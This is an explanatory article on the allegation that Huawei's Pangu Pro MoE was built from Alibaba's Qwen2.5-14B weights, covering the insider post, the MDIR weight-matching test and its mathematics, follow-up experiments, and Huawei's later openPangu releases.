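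Several features nonetheless make the post more credible than a simple attack. The author admitted putting their name on reports they considered dishonest, and conceded that HonestAGI's analysis was perhaps not strong enough. They also acknowledged that their own team's early models were mostly modified versions of older ones. Some of their claims can be tested. They said they were asking Huawei to remove them from the author lists of some Pangu reports, which might show in later versions, although a missing name would not reveal the reason. The DeepSeek allegation is especially easy to test if Huawei releases the model in question. The author said the lab had frozen the weights it loaded, so training did not change them. Those matrices should then match DeepSeek's almost number for number, and a direct comparison would be enough to check.

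The anonymous post adds little independent support for HonestAGI's claim that Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Qwen2.5-14B. The post names the same model, but it was written in response to the controversy, after that model had been publicly named. Its allegation about 135B V2 is not in HonestAGI's paper, but it concerns a different model from Pangu Pro MoE.

The self-described insiders who wrote to HonestAGI also supported the accusation against Pangu Pro MoE. They said a version of Pangu Ultra MoE, a larger model, was "very similar" to DeepSeek-V3. HonestAGI could not check this because Huawei had not yet released Pangu Ultra MoE. The messages closely resemble the anonymous post but do not necessarily corroborate it, because the same person could have written both, or several people could have repeated the same office rumour.

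Huawei's statement of 5 July came before the post, so it can't be a rebuttal, although 羊城晚报 presents the events in the opposite order. Liang and Li treated the author as a whistleblower who had exposed a scandal. In June 2026, after Wang had left Huawei, 羊城晚报 still described the author only as someone claiming to be an employee. That same month Richard Yu, who had taken charge of Pangu in autumn 2025, said that Huawei had led the field early but then "didn't do it well", as 黄昱 reported in *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了*. Yu blamed "various reasons" and did not link the remark to the allegations, so it doesn't confirm them.

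In several notes added after the original post, the author said they were safe for the time being and believed Huawei was searching for the source. They also linked to a GitHub thread of supporters they called comrades. In the last note, they said they were safe and would post less often. A proposed edit to the repository would have replaced the entire text with "Nothing happened", but this was not a retraction by the author.

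## Later tests of the weights and the effects on trust in Chinese models

In August 2025 Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University published a stronger test of the allegation. HonestAGI had reduced each matrix to a single number, but Zhang compared the matrices' contents and tried to recover the correspondence between them, using a method called MDIR (Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction). Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro MoE had reused weights from Qwen2.5-14B. In their February 2026 revision, Zhang and Goldstein tested the method more thoroughly but were more cautious about Pangu.

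### Why related models line up

Each position in a token's list of 5,120 numbers is a channel, and no channel has a predetermined function. An engineer could swap channels 7 and 4,000 in the embedding table and in every matrix that reads or writes the list without changing the model's answers. With some adjustment for the normalization weights, the engineer could also rotate the whole list in its 5,120-dimensional space. The arrangement of channels in a trained model therefore depends on the random weights it started from.

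Further training barely changes that arrangement. A rotation that leaves the model's answers unchanged also leaves its loss unchanged, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. Zhang and Goldstein argue that under ideal conditions some optimizers, including plain gradient descent, preserve the arrangement exactly. Their argument is less strict for AdamW, a common optimizer that scales each weight's step separately. For AdamW, they rely on experience with models trained on trillions of additional tokens. A copy should still line up with its source after such training, whereas two independent models should differ by a random rotation.

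### How the test works

MDIR starts with the embeddings and has four steps.

1. **Find the shared tokens.** Zhang found 101,486 tokens that occur in both vocabularies, about two thirds of each. Because the method matches tokens by their text, it does not matter that the two tokenizers number them differently.
2. **Find the best rotation.** Let $E$ hold Qwen's embeddings for the shared tokens and $E'$ hold Pangu's. The method looks for the rotation (reflections are allowed too) that brings $E$ closest to $E'$, measured by the sum of squared differences:

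$$\tilde U = \arg\min_{X^{T}X = I} \lVert E' - E X^{T} \rVert_F^2$$

3. **Find the nearest reordering.** A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it reorders channels without mixing them. The method picks the $P$ that gives the largest value of

$$c = \operatorname{Tr}(P\tilde U^{T})$$

4. **Calculate how likely the match is by chance.** For models with $n$ channels, the bound is

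$$p \le n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

The trace, written Tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's main diagonal. Here it adds up how strongly each channel in one model corresponds to its partner in the other. If the rotation only reorders the channels, $c$ equals $n$. With two channels, for example, swapping them gives a $c$ of 2, while rotating them by 45 degrees gives at most 1.41.

The exponential in the bound approximates the probability that a random rotation would score at least $c$ against one particular reordering. The method keeps the best-scoring of the $n!$ possible reorderings, so the bound multiplies this probability by $n!$ to account for the number tried.

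### The result for Pangu Pro MoE

Zhang reported a trace of 3862 and a p-value of $10^{-3{,}222{,}373}$. Both models have 5,120 channels, so anyone can check the calculation with $n = 5120$:

$$\log_{10} p \le \log_{10}(5120!) - \frac{3862^2}{2\ln 10} \approx 16{,}770 - 3{,}238{,}761 = -3{,}221{,}991$$

The small difference from the published exponent is consistent with rounding, since a trace of 3862.23 would reproduce it.

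The trace is easier to interpret than the p-value. Dividing it by the number of channels, 5,120, gives about 0.75, which means that an average channel in Pangu corresponds to one channel in Qwen with a strength of 0.75 out of 1. The bound on the p-value drops below 1, and so starts to count as evidence, at a trace of about 278, or 0.05 per channel.

Zhang warned that numerical error makes the exact p-value unreliable, and a change of 1 in the trace would move the exponent by almost 1,700. The formula also omits a constant. However, Zhang's proof shows that the formula overstates the probability of a chance match when the trace is more than half its maximum, as it is here. A trace one tenth as large would still give a p-value of about $10^{-15{,}600}$.

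A tiny p-value also isn't the probability that Huawei is innocent, because it depends on the assumptions that unrelated models differ by a uniformly random rotation and that Zhang compared the right files with working code. An error in those assumptions is far more likely than a chance match.

The embedding match alone could mean that Huawei had borrowed Qwen's embeddings and trained the rest of the model from scratch. Zhang therefore compared the layers too, and found more matches in the attention matrices and the shared experts. The four shared experts in a layer total 5,376 entries in width, so they could hold at most about 39 percent of Qwen's feed-forward network, which is 13,824 entries wide. Still, a match there suggests that the reuse included the feed-forward networks as well as attention.

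### Reordered channels and the question of disguise

If a developer copies a model and simply continues training it, each channel should match the channel in the same position in the original. Training does not ordinarily swap whole channels, and converting a model to a mixture of experts does not require it. A match that appears only after reordering would suggest that someone had shuffled the channels, which would hide the copy from anyone comparing the matrices entry by entry. Shuffling would not have hidden the copy from HonestAGI, which compared standard deviations, because these do not depend on the order of the channels.

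Zhang's August paper includes the Pangu case in its discussion of obfuscation, which means disguising copied weights. A shuffle would fit that description, but the matrices can't show who made the change or why. Zhang and Goldstein also treat replacing a tokenizer as a deliberate attempt to evade detection. Huawei may have had a more ordinary reason to replace the tokenizer, since even the insider said managers chose the vocabulary for uniformity. The evidence that the weights are related is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone tried to conceal the relation.

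### How well the method holds up

The main objection to the p-value is that independent models might not differ by a random rotation, because similar training data and methods could conceivably push them towards similar arrangements. Zhang found no match between pairs of unrelated models, which is evidence against the objection. An experiment with small models addressed it more directly.

Zhang and Goldstein describe four models of 291 million weights each, covering every combination of two datasets and two random seeds, which determine the starting weights. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when trained on different data, but models that shared only a dataset showed no significant match. Models trained on the same data with different seeds did have some block-like patterns in common in their attention matrices, which is a reason to trust the embedding result more than any resemblance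 found only in attention.

This experiment also weakens the idea that Huawei's model resembles Qwen because it was trained on text generated by Qwen, since sharing training data did not make the small models resemble each other. But the experiment did not specifically test training on Qwen's text, and its models were far smaller than Pangu Pro MoE.

The same-seed result shows that two models can match without either being a copy of the other, but a shared seed isn't a realistic explanation for the match between Pangu and Qwen. Alibaba and Huawei would have needed the same seed and software that drew the random numbers in the same order, even though their models have different vocabularies and feed-forward networks.

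In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether a new tokenizer could hide a copy. They set the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B to zero and trained the model on about 12 billion tokens with a different vocabulary. The match with the original model returned as the new embeddings developed.

| Training after the change (billion tokens) | Trace, out of 896 | Channels correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
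| 1.64 | 94.5 | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 896 |

The first trace was too low to be statistically significant, but by 3.28 billion tokens the p-value was about $10^{-4750}$. New embeddings have to work with layers that still use the old arrangement, so training moves them back into that arrangement.

The final trace was 36 percent of its maximum, compared with 75 percent for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. The higher figure would make sense if Huawei's engineers had copied the embeddings of shared tokens instead of starting them from zero. This is only a suggestion, because the two cases differ too much in size and training.

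Adding noise also did little to disguise a model's origin. When the researchers added noise as large as the embeddings themselves to Qwen3-0.6B, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 50.4 to 27.1 percent, close to guessing, but the trace remained at 1,021.96 out of 1,024. A developer trying to hide a copy by damaging it could easily ruin the model before removing the trace, although training on dirty data, as the insider alleged Huawei's engineers did, is not the same as adding noise.

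MDIR also classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly, including the few that HonestAGI's simpler method had misclassified. Any cutoff between 0.001 and $10^{-125{,}105}$ gave the same classifications. In a further comparison of 25 models, it identified two mixture-of-experts models that Alibaba had openly upcycled from its own dense models. These are the closest documented parallels to the alleged conversion, and they show that the method can detect that kind of relation.

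### Who copied whom

MDIR can't establish the direction of copying, because swapping the two models gives the same trace. That conclusion depends on the release dates. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B in September 2024, nine months before Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE. Alibaba would have needed secret access to unreleased weights to copy Huawei, and no public evidence suggests that it had such access.

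The method also can't determine which two of three related models are closest, as Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge. Pangu Pro MoE could therefore descend from Qwen2.5-14B itself or from one of its derivatives, such as the version Alibaba trained further for programming, and either origin would contradict Huawei's denial.

The February 2026 revision lists Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin". Its main text no longer presents the Pangu result as a separate case, and a closing statement describes the method as "not designed to make direct accusations against any entity". This differs from the August version but is not a retraction. The revision contains no measurement that contradicts the earlier result, and its additional experiments make the method more credible. "Unclear origin" is also a reasonable label for a model whose developer disputes the conclusion.

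The larger weakness is that the result rests on one researcher's analysis. No other group appears to have published a test of this pair using MDIR or a comparable method, and Huawei doesn't appear to have answered Zhang's findings. An ordinary computer could repeat the central comparison, since each model's embeddings for the shared tokens contain about 520 million numbers, or roughly one gigabyte at 16-bit precision.

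In Chen and colleagues' August 2026 comparison, two established fingerprints, AWM and HuReF, gave scores close to zero for independently developed models, while HonestAGI's statistic did not. This gives some reason to think that a high score for Pangu and Qwen on either fingerprint would support Zhang's result.

### Huawei after the dispute

Wang Yunhe, whose lab the insider had accused of building Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen, left Huawei in March 2026, eight months after the dispute. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused his departure. In June, 羊城晚报 and 快科技 brought up the accusations again in reports on Huawei researchers who had left to start companies.

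The dispute does not appear to have led to a formal outcome. It seems that neither company has published an audit of the model, Alibaba has not brought a public licence claim, and Huawei has not corrected its paper, *Pangu Pro MoE*, to address the allegation. The companies may have settled the matter privately.

Huawei continued to release Pangu models. According to Huawei's model card, openPangu-R-72B-2512, a mixture of experts similar in size to Pangu Pro MoE, was trained on 24 trillion tokens with Ascend chips. Huawei released a much larger model, openPangu-2.0-Pro, on 31 July 2026. According to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), it has 505 billion weights, uses 18 billion for each token and was trained on about 34 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that training took nearly three times as much computation as the run Huawei reported for Pangu Pro MoE.

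Huawei says it pretrained openPangu-2.0-Pro entirely on Ascend 910B chips, without Nvidia hardware (Open Source For You, *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code*, 2026). If so, the model is better evidence of Ascend's capabilities than the disputed model. However, Huawei's statement covers the chips, not the starting weights. 智东西 noted that the technical report compared the model only with the smaller openPangu-2.0-Flash and included no results from other companies' models.

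The new model uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a shorter list of numbers. Its attention matrices therefore have different shapes from those of Qwen2.5-14B, so Huawei could not have copied them over without conversion. This doesn't rule out other sources, but outsiders can examine the published weights.

On 28 September 2026, Huawei released the pretraining and fine-tuning code for the openPangu-2.0 series, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). The code can train a model from scratch or continue from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, according to 李's *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (2026). The release so makes Huawei's training process easier to study, but it does not show which weights a particular run started from. Huawei's cloud service added a successor, openPangu-2.1-Pro, on 16 November, according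 to TMTPost's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro上线华为云*.

### Trust in Chinese open-weight models

Commentators quickly treated the dispute as damaging. On 8 July 2025, Trivium China's *Is Huawei's Pangu model a Qwen knockoff?* called it "a growing AI scandal". zhangxinyue argued that wider use of generative AI made clearer licensing rules and better enforcement critical. Both were responding to HonestAGI's evidence, a month before Zhang published the stronger test. Their articles do not show whether companies or governments changed which models they used.

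No published measurement appears to show that the dispute affected the adoption of Chinese models, and no government or company appears to have introduced a procurement rule because of it. An effect on Pangu Pro MoE itself would be hard to measure because the accusation came so soon after the release that there was almost no prior period of normal use for comparison.

The available usage figures can't fill that gap. 李 reported that openPangu-2.0-Pro had 8,834 downloads from the Chinese hosting platform AtomGit about two months after its release. That count covers only one platform and a different model from Pangu Pro MoE, and few organizations have the hardware to run the model's 505 billion weights. zhangxinyue relayed Huawei Cloud's figure of more than 400 uses of Pangu across over 30 industries, but that figure dates from the start of the dispute and covers a family that also includes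 models for images and scientific computing.

The dispute is also a poor basis for distrusting Chinese models as a group. The model that Huawei allegedly copied was Chinese, and the researcher who produced the strongest evidence worked at a Chinese university. The case raises no doubts about the origin of Alibaba's Qwen. But it does give users a reason to check a developer's account of a model's origin, particularly when that account supports a commercial claim such as the quality of a new chip.

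Open weights make such checks possible but aren't a record of how a developer built the model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, notes that few developers also share their training data and code. With weights alone, an outsider can compare a model only with others whose weights are available, so the test can't reveal a source model that its owner has never published.

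Without access to weights, investigators have to rely on a model's answers. Zhang and Goldstein cite a 2024 dispute over whether the Llama3-V project had copied MiniCPM, a model from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB. Investigators asked the models to read rare inscriptions on oracle bones, which few models would have learned to translate. That approach worked because the investigators knew of an unusual skill to test. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which often give nearly identical answers even when they share no weights.
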